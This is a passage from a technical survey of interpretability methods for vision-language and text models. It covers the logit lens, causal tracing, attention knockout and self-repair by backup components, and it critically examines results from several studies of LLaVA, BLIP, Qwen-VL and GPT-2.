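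The layer at which a word becomes readable also depends on the object. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) applied the logit lens to image tokens in a vision-language model and found that "hat" and "bowl" were readable in the earliest layers, while the tokens for a plate were uninformative until the middle layers. *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026) reports that layers 3–23 of a model that estimates flood depth from photographs gave mostly incoherent word fragments, and that words such as "flood" and "vehicles" appeared only near the final layer.

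*A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a more regular pattern. It estimates how much information about the answer is available only when the image and the question are combined. On both a general and a medical set of questions, this quantity rose in the middle-to-late layers and jumped again at the last layer. The analysis leaves out Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B because the logit lens gave no meaningful intermediate predictions for them, so the pattern describes only models for which the logit lens works.

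The layer at which a concept seems to appear can depend more on the readout method than on the task. *LatentLens* (2026) reports that with the logit lens, fewer than 25% of image tokens were interpretable in the lower layers of every model tested, but 60–80% were at layers 24 and 30 of the models built on the language model OLMo. With the paper's own method, roughly 60–85% were interpretable at almost every layer. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), the logit lens translated image patches at layers 26–28 into commas and articles. After the researchers removed a component common to text representations, the same patches gave words such as "bench" and "refrigerator". The patches already contained this information, so a concept's late first appearance under one lens is poor evidence that the model formed it late.

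### Why readable does not mean computed

Even a perfectly accurate readout would show only the sum of everything written to the residual stream so far. Suppose the score for "horse" starts at 0 and each layer from the third onward adds one point, while "dog" stays at 5.5. "Horse" overtakes "dog" at layer 8, but layer 8 added no more than each of the five layers before it. Wu and colleagues plot surprisal after every layer, which shows more of a gradual build-up than recording only the top word.

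The information may also arrive in a form that the lens doesn't decode as the answer. A readout that tracked only the Chinese word in Llama-3 would detect it long after the English equivalent had appeared. Wu, Yu and colleagues showed that such intermediate states affect the output. In sums such as 4 = 1 + 3, they shifted the state before the last number from "three" towards "two". The model then wrote the smaller numeral and added "+1", which kept the sum correct, at rates that reached 90% or more.

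In a test on LLaVA, a vision-language model, Jiang and colleagues increased attention to the image in one band of layers at a time and counted how many captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image.

| Layers with increased attention | Captions with a non-existent object |
|---|---|
| None | 53.0% |
| 0–4 | 31.0% |
| 5–18 | 25.0% |
| 19–26 | 53.4% |
| 27–31 | 53.4% |

The image tokens are readable with the logit lens in layers 19–26, but increasing attention to them in those layers didn't help. The gains came from increasing it in earlier layers, where the logit lens reveals little. A likely explanation is that by layer 19 the information needed to name the object has already reached the position where the name will be produced, in a form that isn't yet a word. The comparison doesn't show that layers 5–18 matter most, because that band has fourteen layers and the first band has only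 five. The effect per layer was larger in layers 0–4.

The test also shows why the position of a readout matters. Jiang and colleagues read the image tokens, while Wu and colleagues read the position that predicts the word. An image token can become readable as "horse" after that position has stopped using it, or long before that position attends to it. *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026), which studies how Qwen3-VL reads text inside images, therefore measures the two depths separately. It uses the logit lens to find the layers where written characters turn into words in the image tokens, and blocks attention layer by layer to find where the answer draws on those tokens.

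In the small model, surprisal starts to fall at layer 7, so the transfer probably began there or earlier. Heads in earlier layers could have moved some information about "horse" to "the" in a form that the tuned lens can't read, so a search confined to layers 7–9 might miss them.

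## Causal tracing: restoring or swapping internal states

Activation patching can directly test which internal states a model's answer depends on, which the readouts of Wu and colleagues' 12-layer model can't show. Causal tracing, its best-known form, copies the state at each layer and token position, one at a time, from one run into another and maps how each copy affects the answer.

### The three runs

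For the prompt about the painted horse, which ends in "my favorite animal is the", the procedure is as follows:

1. Clean run. The researchers run the model on the horse scene and store the residual stream at every position after every layer.
2. Corrupted run. They replace "horse" in the scene with "spoon" and record the probability of the spoken "horse".
3. Patched run. They run the spoon prompt again, but overwrite the vector at one position after one layer with the stored vector from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual from the altered state.

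The third step fills one cell of the map and must be repeated for each layer and token position. For a 12-layer model and a 20-token prompt, filling the map for a single pair of scenes takes 240 patched runs.

If heads in layers 7–9 carry information about the horse directly from the scene's noun to "the" at the end of the remark, restoring the noun's position should bring back "horse" at any layer up to the sixth, because those heads read it later. Restoring it after layer 9 should have almost no effect. Restoring "the" should have no effect before layer 7 and a nearly full effect after layer 9. If the information travels through "animal" instead, restoring that position should also work for a few layers in between.

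Such a map shows where the information is at each depth, but not which layer put it there. To find out, researchers copy only the output of one layer's attention or feed-forward part and leave the rest of the stream corrupted.

### Origin in the study of facts

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the three runs to find where a language model recalls facts. The method builds on causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Vig and colleagues had already used this analysis to study gender bias in language models.

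One of their prompts was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL should complete with "Seattle". To corrupt it, they added random noise to the input vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", with a standard deviation three times that of the vectors. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. Restoring the last token of the prompt in the final layers also worked, as expected.

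At the subject's last token, Meng and colleagues recovered up to 6.6 points by restoring only feed-forward outputs and 1.6 by restoring only attention outputs. They then restored a state at that token while holding the feed-forward outputs of later layers at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, so those states had acted through the later feed-forward layers. Holding the attention outputs in the same way made no such difference.

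These results don't apply to the horse example. Nothing in the prompt links the Space Needle to Seattle, so the model must retrieve the city from its weights. The horse is in the prompt, and only attention can move information about it to the end of the remark.

### Direction and number of layers

Meng and colleagues copied clean states into a corrupted run. Researchers can also copy corrupted states into a clean run and check whether the model still answers correctly. As with heads, the first method tests whether the clean states are sufficient for the correct answer and the second tests whether they are necessary, so the results can differ.

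When both runs use ordinary inputs, the labels "clean" and "corrupted" are interchangeable. Copying a state from a horse run into a cow run restores "horse" and breaks "cow" at the same time. This is a harder test than restoring a state in a noisy run, because every state the researchers don't replace still favours "cow".

Researchers must also decide how many layers to restore at once. The output of a single layer is often too small a part of the stream to change the answer, so many studies restore a window of neighbouring layers. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which mainly examines whether tracing helps researchers edit facts, a window of three centred on layer 10 restores layers 9, 10 and 11. The paper uses windows of five by default and ten in one illustration. GPT-J, the model it studies, has 28 layers, so a window of ten covers more than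 a third of them. We can't tell from a peak on such a map which layer in the window matters.

Windows matter less for the whole residual stream because it already contains the earlier layers' contributions. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, swapped whole states between runs with different images and found no difference between single layers and windows.

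### Scoring a patch

The usual measure is the restoration score, the share of the difference between two runs that the patch recovers:

$$R = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{baseline}}}{P_{\text{target}} - P_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The patch copies a state from the target run into the baseline run. All three probabilities are for the target run's answer. Suppose "horse" has a probability of 0.02 in the spoon run (the baseline), 0.90 in the horse run (the target), and 0.68 after the patch. The score is (0.68 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or 0.75, so the patch recovers three quarters of the difference between the runs.

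The score is negative if the patch makes "horse" even less likely, and above 1 if it overshoots. Salazar and colleagues clip such values to 0 or 1, because they can arise by accident when the two runs barely differ. Clipping prevents one odd pair from dominating the average, but it can also make an effect appear where there is none on average. If a patch scores +0.3 on half the pairs and −0.3 on the other half, the true average is zero and the clipped average is 0.15.

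An alternative is the logit difference. A logit is the score the model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The two measures can rank patches differently. In the invented example below, "horse" and "cow" share all the probability, and each of four patches adds 2 to the logit difference.

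| Run | Logit of "horse" minus "cow" | Probability of "horse" | Restoration by logits | Restoration by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow run | −4 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One patch | −2 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Two patches | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Three patches | 2 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Four patches, or horse run | 4 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every patch contributes equally, but when measured by probability, the first recovers 10% and the second 40%. A search that tries patches one at a time and scores them by probability may therefore miss components that matter together.

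The logit difference can also miss information that a patch conveys. A patch that conveys only "an animal" raises the logits of "horse" and "cow" equally, so the difference between them doesn't change. The same patch would increase the difference if "cow" were replaced with "spoon".

### Corrupting an image

Researchers can corrupt a text by swapping one word for another, but an image has no single token to swap. Different ways of corrupting an image remove different information, so what a successful patch restores depends on the method used.

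| Corruption | What differs between the runs | What a patch may restore |
|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole image | Nearly everything visible | The object, its surroundings, or the general look of a photograph |
| Blur | Fine detail, while large areas of colour survive | Edges and textures |
| Counterfactual image | One fact, if the images match well | That fact |
| Different words in the question | The question, but not the image | The question's reference to the image |

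*Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) applied causal tracing to BLIP, a vision-language model. BLIP's question encoder reads the image through cross-attention, in which word positions attend to image vectors kept separate from the word sequence. A decoder then produces the answer. Palit and colleagues used questions such as "What is the color of the animal?" because BLIP answered 80% of the colour questions correctly but did much worse on location and counting.

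The researchers corrupted all 577 image vectors by multiplying them by random noise with a mean of 1. To choose the noise strength, they tried values from 0.1 to 30 on 200 questions, with ten runs each. Weak noise left little to restore, very strong noise made restoration impossible, and some settings gave negative scores, so they chose 5. In the question encoder (layers 0–11), restoration had a substantial effect only at layer 11. In the decoder, the effect was concentrated in layers 9–11.

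Palit and colleagues offer two explanations. The image may be irrelevant until the last layers, or the last layers may override earlier ones that also contribute. The second explanation fits BLIP's design, because after researchers restore a state in layer 3, the later layers read the corrupted image again and can undo the restoration.

But the noise itself may also be responsible. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) compared noise with pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass, and used questions that offered both answers. In BLIP and LLaVA, noise showed effects only in the last feed-forward layers, whereas the image pairs also showed effects in the middle ones. BLIP rereads the altered image whether it contains noise or a different animal, so rereading alone can't explain Palit and colleagues' result.

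Their case against noise draws on work with text. Golovanevsky and colleagues report that Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that noise can produce illusory results and recommended swapping in a related word instead. Noise creates inputs unlike the model's training data, so the corrupted run may fail for reasons unrelated to the missing object. Swapping in a goat gives the model an ordinary input with a different correct answer.

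Golovanevsky and colleagues also support their use of image pairs by pointing to earlier studies of language models in which the middle layers matter. This is weak support, since vision-language models might work differently. Their check with Stable Diffusion is better evidence. When they used it to redraw part of an image, for example to move a man from sand to a chair, the maps closely resembled those from pairs of real photographs. Real pairs have unmatched backgrounds and redrawn images have drawing errors, so the similar maps suggest that neither flaw affected the results much.

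The experiment's BLIP traces cover only correct answers, and BLIP gave exactly the expected answer to only 16% of the questions about subjects, verbs and objects. The questions also name both options, which Salazar and colleagues found changes how Qwen3-VL-4B uses the image.

### Two traces of LLaVA

LLaVA places image tokens in the same sequence as the words, so researchers can trace both in a single causal map. In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) first tried adding noise to the image tokens and to the words that refer to the image. Restoring the original activations did not recover the answer at any layer, even in windows of ten layers. LLaVA has 576 image tokens, so restoring one position leaves hundreds of others corrupted.

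They then changed the question instead of the image. For a picture of the Space Needle with the question "Which city is this building located in?", they replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal", so that the model no longer needed the picture. They copied the outputs of feed-forward or attention layers from the original run into the altered run and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned. Their collection has 9,700 questions, about half from a set that requires general knowledge.

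In LLaVA, restoring feed-forward layers 1–4 at the words "this building" brought the answer back. In the language model without images, the corresponding layers were 4–7. Restoring a window of one layer was enough to find an effect in LLaVA, though a window of three gave more consistent results. The language model needed a window of five. Basu and colleagues conclude that LLaVA retrieves information earlier and uses less of its stored memory.

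Both runs contain the same picture and first differ at the words "this building", so this trace does not show where the image enters the answer. An early effect at those words is unsurprising, because the corruption entered there. A small window could also mean that this corruption is easy to undo, so it need not reflect how much stored memory the model uses.

To follow the information further, Basu and colleagues calculated how much each position contributes to another through attention, including what the heads copy. The largest contributions from "this building" to the last token occurred in layers 16 and 17. This is consistent with a transfer in the middle layers, but the evidence is only correlational.

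Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat whether a particular object was in each of 500 photographs. The object was always present. They added Gaussian noise to the whole photograph and measured how far restoring the original internal states recovered the probability of "yes". They restored tokens in groups, such as all the image tokens on the object, the words that name it, or the last token, rather than one at a time.

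At the last token, attention outputs had their strongest effect in the middle layers. The effect of feed-forward outputs moved from the object's image tokens in early layers to the words naming the object in middle layers, and then to the last token. In a separate measurement on 3,000 questions, the last token's attention to the object and its name rose sharply around layer 15 of 32. These findings place the transfer near the middle of models much larger than Wu and colleagues'. Unlike saliency results, they come from an intervention.

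The evidence that the transfer concerns the object is weaker. The right answer is always "yes", and a model may say "no" to almost any question about an image full of noise. A patch could therefore restore "yes" by conveying only that the picture is clear, not that it contains a dog. Replacing the dog with a cat and leaving the rest of the photograph intact would distinguish between these explanations. The groups' scores also aren't directly comparable, because an object may cover dozens of tokens while the last token is only one.

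In a further test, Li and colleagues added the outputs of the highest-scoring middle layers to later layers, which raised LLaVA's accuracy on a hard set of questions about present and absent objects from 79.0% to 85.2%. Pushing the model towards "yes" would not help with absent objects, so this partly answers the objection. Accuracy was 78.5% when they confined the change to the first ten layers and 80.4% when they confined it to the last ten. This supports a special role for the middle layers, though a comparison with randomly chosen middle layers would show whether the trace had found the right ones.

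Li's and Basu's teams both used noise for causal tracing on LLaVA, but only Li's found a clear pattern. Li and colleagues added the noise to the pixels, before the vision encoder, and restored whole groups of tokens. Basu and colleagues added it after the encoder, corrupted some words as well, and restored one position at a time. Any of these differences could explain why the results differ, so finding no effect at a layer is poor evidence that the layer plays no part.

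### Do the important image tokens lie on the object?

In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) tested whether the most important image tokens inside a vision encoder lie on the object the model names, such as the horse in a picture of a horse, as we might expect. They began with CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text such as "the lady with the blue shirt". They added noise to the image, restored one token in one layer at a time, and calculated what share of the lost matching score each restoration recovered.

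They compared this causal effect with the token's intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by its patch and the box around the object divided by the total area the two cover. Over 100 samples, the correlation between effect and IoU was only 0.062. One token, for example, had an effect of 0.718 and an IoU of 0.049. They concluded that a token can be causally important without lying on the object.

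The example doesn't show this. For a patch that lies wholly inside a box with an area of $n$ patches, the shared area is one patch and the total area is $n$ patches, so

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{1}{n}$$

A patch entirely inside a box about 20 patches large has an IoU of 0.049. In one version of CLIP, which divides an image into 14 × 14 patches, that box would fill about a tenth of the picture, a plausible size for a person. A patch half inside a box of about ten patches would have the same IoU. The IoU therefore doesn't show whether the token with the effect of 0.718 lies entirely inside the lady's box or partly outside it.

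Within one image, the small values don't affect the correlation, because dividing every overlap by the same number leaves it unchanged. They do matter if the researchers pool tokens from different images, because a patch in the middle of a large horse then gets a low value and a patch on a small cup gets a high one, even though each patch lies on its object. Kumar S and colleagues don't say whether they pooled the tokens.

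A low correlation can also arise when the important token lies exactly where it should. Suppose an encoder has 12 layers and 196 patches, which makes 2,352 combinations of layer and patch. The object covers 20 patches, and only one combination has any effect, a patch on the object in a single layer. The correlation is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2351}}\,\sqrt{\frac{1 - 20/196}{20/196}} \approx 0.061$$

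The result is close to 0.062 only by coincidence, but it shows how little we can infer from that number. If all 20 patches had the same effect in every layer, the correlation would be 1, so the measure is higher when an effect covers the whole object evenly. Kumar S and colleagues also found low correlations within individual layers. In the invented case, the correlation within the one important layer would still be only 0.21.

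They repeated the test on larger models, using blur and the kind of noise used to train image generators. Across the five models with repeated runs, the average correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.09 with noise and from −0.02 to 0.05 with blur. The same objections apply, and more strongly where an image has more tokens. The size of the effects also depended on the type of corruption. For Qwen-2.5, the largest effect averaged 0.54 with noise and 0.80 with blur.

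Another result in the same table points the other way. For LLaVA-1.5 with noise, about two tokens were both among those with the largest effects and among those that overlapped the object most. The accompanying figures suggest that each group held ten tokens. If so, two groups drawn at random from the 576 tokens would share about 0.17 tokens on average, so the important tokens would lie on the object far more often than chance predicts. The table needs checking, though, because it also contains a negative value for a measure of overlap that can't fall below zero.

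The stronger evidence for Kumar S and colleagues' claim is that several of CLIP's most important tokens had no overlap with the box, which the size of the box can't explain. Still, a token outside the box may contain information about the object, because the encoder's attention layers mix information between patches. Basu and colleagues found something similar in LLaVA, where the words referring to the image drew most on the last 36 or so of the 576 image tokens. In a 24 × 24 grid, these cover the bottom row and a half, wherever the object is.

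Noise makes the question even harder to answer because it corrupts the background as well as the lady, so restoring a background token may help simply by restoring the scene. A more informative experiment would change only the colour of her shirt, restore all the shirt patches together, and compare the effect with restoring the same number of patches elsewhere. Repeating this at each layer, starting from the first, would show at which layer information about the shirt spreads to other tokens.

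## Blocking attention between words and image, and how models reroute

Patching shows which positions hold information that affects the answer, but not how the information got there. When a model answers a question about a picture, the last token might get information directly from the image, or from question words that got it from the image first. Attention knockout tests such links by blocking chosen positions from attending to chosen others. Geva and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to study how language models recall facts. Other researchers applied it to vision-language models and reached conflicting conclusions.

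### The mask and the routes

Transformers already block some attention, because no position may attend to a later one. They do this with a mask, a number added to each attention score before the softmax function turns the scores into weights. Knockout extends the mask to a set of links $r$:

$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d}} + M_{t,t'}\right), \qquad M_{t,t'} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } t' > t \text{ or } (t,t') \in r \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

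Here $q_t$ is the query vector at position $t$, $k_{t'}$ is the key vector at position $t'$, and $d$ is their dimension. A score of minus infinity gives a weight of zero.

Knocking out attention to one source of information strengthens attention to the others, because the remaining weights must still add up to one. If a head places 0.4 of its attention on the patches that show a horse and researchers block those patches, every other weight in that head rises by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

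In models such as LLaVA and Qwen3-VL, the image comes before the question, and the last token predicts the answer. Salazar and colleagues distinguish two routes between them:

- The direct route is a single link, from the image to the last token.
- The text-mediated route has two links, from the image to the question words and from the question words to the last token.

If no other tokens connect the image to the answer, blocking either link of the text-mediated route should close it.

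### Two knockout studies that disagree

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) studied how LLaVA-1.5-7B names objects in photographs. When they replaced the image tokens on and immediately around an object with an average image token, the model failed 87% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, such as "What is on the bed?" Replacing 40 random tokens caused no failures, so most of the information about the object was in the tokens at or near its place in the image.

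Neo and colleagues then left the tokens intact but blocked the last token from attending to them. Blocking in the first ten layers had no effect. Blocking in layers 15–24 reduced performance to 82% of its original level, and blocking in all layers reduced it to 67%. They concluded that the model reads the object directly from the image in the middle to late layers. But the model kept two thirds of its performance even with all layers blocked, and the question words could still attend to the image.

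They also tested Basu and colleagues' suggestion that the model summarizes the image in the last row of image tokens. Blocking that row from the rest of the image had no effect, so the language model doesn't need to build a summary there for this task, although the vision encoder could already have put one there.

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion with four LLaVA models. They used six types of question, such as "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?", and blocked links in windows of nine layers. These were their main results for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers:

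| Blocked link | Effect on the probability of the answer |
|---|---|
| Image to last token | Almost none, except slightly for one question type |
| Question words to last token | Falls by up to about 30% for questions like the one about the door, in the middle layers |
| Image to question words | Falls by about 60% on average in layers 0–4, and by about 21% around layer 10 for four question types |

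When Zhang and colleagues blocked attention to different parts of the image separately, the drop in the lowest layers came mainly from blocking patches outside the objects in the question, and the drop around layer 10 came mainly from blocking the objects themselves. They concluded that information about the whole scene moves into the question words first, followed by information about the relevant objects, and that the result then moves from those words to the last token.

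Differences between the questions could explain the disagreement. Neo's team asked for the name of an object that the question doesn't mention, but none of the examples Zhang's team gives for its six question types asks for this. The size of the window matters too. Blocking nine layers leaves 31 open, so if the last token can read the image at many depths, blocking any single window wouldn't reveal that it does.

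### Which route the model uses

Salazar and colleagues argue that models have both routes, and that which one they use depends on the task. They worked mainly with Qwen3-VL-4B on three tasks. In recognition, the model names an object or shape. In spatial relations, it gives the position of one object relative to another, and in localisation, it gives the position of an object within the image. Each task had 400 synthetic images of coloured shapes and a set of natural images. Without the image, the model scored about 25% on the questions about shapes, which is chance with four possible answers.

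Their main test uses pairs of images that share a question but have different answers, such as a circle and a square in the same place. They run the model on the circle image but replace the question words' states in every layer with those from the square run. The words are the same in both runs, so their states differ only in what they have taken in from the image. The last token can now get information about the circle from the image tokens or about the square from the question words, and the model's answer shows which source it relies on. Du and colleagues' test with conflicting colours works on the same principle.

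In recognition, the answer followed the image in 100% of the shape pairs and 96.7% of the natural pairs. In spatial relations, it followed the question words in 98% and 91.4%. Patching one layer at a time showed that information about relations moves from the image tokens to the question words and then to the last token. Replacing the image tokens changed the answer in the early layers, replacing the question words changed it in the middle layers, and replacing the last token changed it in the late layers. In recognition, replacing the question words had no effect at any layer. The larger 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL showed the same overall pattern.

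In localisation, the answer followed the image in every pair of shape images, but it followed the question words in 89.9% of the pairs of natural images. Salazar and colleagues suggest that natural scenes contain other objects, so the model may first have to find the one in the question. The comparison has limits, though. For 184 of the 400 images of shapes, the model's preferred answer was "center", although no shape was ever there. It still scored 100% because the researchers considered only the four valid answers. The natural pairs were also mirror images and tested only left and right.

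LLaVA-1.5-7B used the text-mediated route for localisation with both kinds of image. A separate study, *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026), blocked every token after the image from attending to the object's tokens. In LLaVA models, blocking this attention in the early to middle layers hurt localisation, but blocking it in later layers had little effect. The block covers both routes, so the result doesn't show which one the models used, but it is what we would expect if the question words pick up the object's position early.

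The prompt can also change the route. When the prompt asked for a single word, recognition was direct. When it listed the possible answers, replacing the question words in the middle layers often changed the answer. Four rewordings without the list did not change the route for the shapes. When a question lists the options, as in "Is this a horse or a cow?", the model may use the image only to select one of the words and then copy it. This may be why Zhang and colleagues found that image information passed through the question words, since half of their question types list the options.

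### Which routes the model needs

Salazar and colleagues blocked each link in all layers and found almost no effect on recognition, though we might expect blocking the direct route to ruin recognition if it relies on that route. In a further test, they replaced the image with noise and gave the question words their states from the run with the real image. The table combines these results with those of the paired test and gives changes in accuracy in percentage points.

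| Task and images | Answers that follow the image | Change after blocking image to last token | Change after blocking image to question words | Accuracy from question words with a noise image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, shapes | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Recognition, natural | 96.7% | +1.4 | −2.7 | 81.9% |
| Relations, shapes | 2.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 | 100% |
| Relations, natural | 8.6% | −1.5 | −34.9 | 94.9% |
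| Localisation, shapes | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Localisation, natural | 10.1% | +3.6 | −18.3 | 95.8% |

The results are compatible because the tests measure different things. The paired test shows which route the model uses when both are available. Knockout shows whether it needs a route, and the noise test shows whether the question words are sufficient without a usable image. In recognition, the question words hold enough information to give the answer, but the model normally takes it from the image tokens.

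A model can also use a route that is only partly necessary. On natural images, blocking attention from the question words to the image reduced accuracy on relations from 85.1% to about 50%. Without any image the model scored only 26.4%, so some of the image information still reached it by another route.

The 81.9% figure also depends on the type of corruption, and rose to 91.7% when the researchers used a black image instead of noise. The 100% for localising shapes means only that the right position ranked highest among the four valid answers. The model's top prediction overall was "center" for 399 of the 400 images, and the restoration score was only 0.08.

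### Leaks and hidden dependence

Chat models surround the question with special tokens that mark, for example, where the model's reply begins. Salazar and colleagues left these tokens out of every block and patch. For relations in natural images, stopping the question words from attending to the image lowered the score by 34.9 points, but stopping the last token from attending to the question words lowered it by 1.5. If the information could travel only from the image to the question words and then straight to the last token, both blocks should do similar damage. Salazar and colleagues raise two possible explanations. A special token after the question could carry information from the question words to the last token, or the model could switch to the direct route from the image to the last token.

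Special tokens complicate the recognition result too. With the direct route blocked, they might carry the image information, so the unchanged accuracy doesn't prove that the question words did. The noise test shows only that the question words could have. Blocking both the direct route and the link from the image to the question words would be more informative. If accuracy then collapsed, the question words had been the backup, whereas if it held, the information must be getting through the special tokens.

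Salazar and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5-7B are also puzzling. Paired patching gave the same pattern for recognition as in Qwen3-VL-4B, where the answer seemed to come directly from the image rather than through the question words. Yet blocking the question words from the image reduced LLaVA's accuracy on shapes from 100% to 24.5%, exactly what it scored without an image.

One explanation is that the question words carry something other than the shape, such as its position in the image. The two shapes in a pair always have the same position and colour, so replacing the question words' states would leave the position information unchanged. Blocking the question words' attention to the image would remove that information, and the last token might then fail to retrieve the shape. The block may also put the question words into states that never occurred in training. Either way, paired patching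 shows only which route carries the fact that differs between the two images.

It is also unclear why blocking the direct route caused a loss for Neo and colleagues but not for Salazar and colleagues, even on Neo's own questions. They tested different models, so this isn't a failed replication. Neo and colleagues also blocked only the object and its surroundings. The remaining image tokens then received more attention and may have led the model toward wrong answers, such as a pillow on the bed. Salazar and colleagues blocked the whole image, which removes such distractions.

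All these results come from predicting a single token. Salazar and colleagues found the same routes when they supplied the start of an answer, such as "It is a", but they still measured only the next token. In a longer answer, each generated word can also attend to the image and pass information to later words. *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) therefore treats generated words as a separate group in its knockouts. It finds that the question words hold enough information about the whole image for the model to describe it.

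### Two accounts of spatial reasoning

The distinction between the routes also helps reconcile two studies of spatial reasoning. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked questions such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" and swapped internal states between a photograph and its mirror image. Swapping the image tokens changed the answer in early layers, and swapping all the text tokens changed it in later layers. Swapping just the object words had an effect in a narrow band of middle layers.

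To isolate what these words carry, Kang and colleagues placed $N$ different objects in each cell of a 4×4 grid and computed

$$\Delta_L(i,j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\phi_L(o_n; i,j) - \bar{\phi}_L(o_n)\Big]$$

Here $\phi_L(o_n; i,j)$ is the state of the word for object $o_n$ after layer $L$ when the object is in cell $(i,j)$, and $\bar{\phi}_L(o_n)$ is its average over all the cells. Subtracting the average removes what is specific to the object and leaves a vector that represents the position, which the researchers call a spatial ID. They then added the ID of one side to the state of an object's word and subtracted the ID of the other side. Across 11 models, this reversed a median of about 64% of the answers, compared with about 30% for random vectors of the same length. The random vectors' effect shows that the edits were strong, but the larger effect of the spatial IDs supports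 a role for the position itself.

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) showed models three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of the square to the left or right of another. In one example, the answer for the first image is red, the colour of its left-hand square. The second image has different colours, and the answer is black, the colour of its right-hand square. Cui and colleagues copied the last token's state from the second run into the first, one layer at a time.

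| Layer of Qwen2-VL-7B | Answer after copying | What the copied state conveys |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | Red, as before | Nothing that changes the answer |
| 20–22 | Blue, the right-hand square of the first image | Which square to choose |
| 23–27 | Black, the right-hand square of the second image | The colour itself |

The last token therefore encodes the square's position in the row before it encodes the colour. In layers 20–22 it still has to retrieve the colour, and it does so from the image in the run it is now part of.

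Salazar and colleagues attribute the difference between the studies to the task. Kang's question is about a relation, and information about it passes through the words, while Cui's is about a colour, which can reach the last token from the image. This explanation fits the results, but Cui's question also contains a relation. The last token needs information about which square the question means, and that information may come through the words.

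Cui and colleagues also found a backup, within the image tokens. Swapping the order information in the tokens of the left and right squares did not reliably change the answer, but swapping it in both the squares and the strips of background around them reliably changed the answer in every layer up to 24. Order information is therefore spread well beyond the objects, unlike the identity information in Neo's experiment. The order information comes mainly from the vision encoder.

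When Cui and colleagues removed this information from the encoder's output, accuracy fell but stayed above chance. Swapping only the squares' tokens in layers 11–20 now changed the answer, so the language model had apparently rebuilt the order itself. Researchers who started with the damaged input would have found this mechanism and could have mistaken it for the main one.

### Self-repair in text models

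Researchers had already found backups in models that process only text. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Kevin Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help produce "Mary". In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues report that the logit for "Mary" is normally 2.57 higher than the logit for "John". Removing the three heads changes this difference by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

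McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation between whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter model that recalled facts. For each attention layer, they measured how much it directly adds to the answer's logit and how far the logit falls when they replace the layer's output with one from another prompt. For example, if a layer adds 2.0 but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.6, the rest of the model has made up 1.4, or 70% of the loss. They found that the model made up about 70% for the middle layers.

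The compensation came partly from a later attention layer, which contributed more than before. The rest came from late feed-forward layers that normally reduce the leading answer's score but now reduced it less. Kevin Wang's team had suggested that backups arise from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

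Salazar and colleagues regard the rerouting in vision-language models as a stronger form of this effect, because accuracy hardly falls. But a change in accuracy can't be compared directly with a share of a logit, since a model can lose much of its preference for the right answer and still rank it first. Some of the rerouting may also be a side effect of the mask, because blocking the image automatically increases the attention on the question words, which already hold the answer.

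### Finding the backup

An inactive backup is hard to find in an intact model, because removing it makes no difference. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, therefore removes each candidate head $u$ twice, once from the intact model and once after removing a known set of heads $S$. Its score is

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u \mid S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

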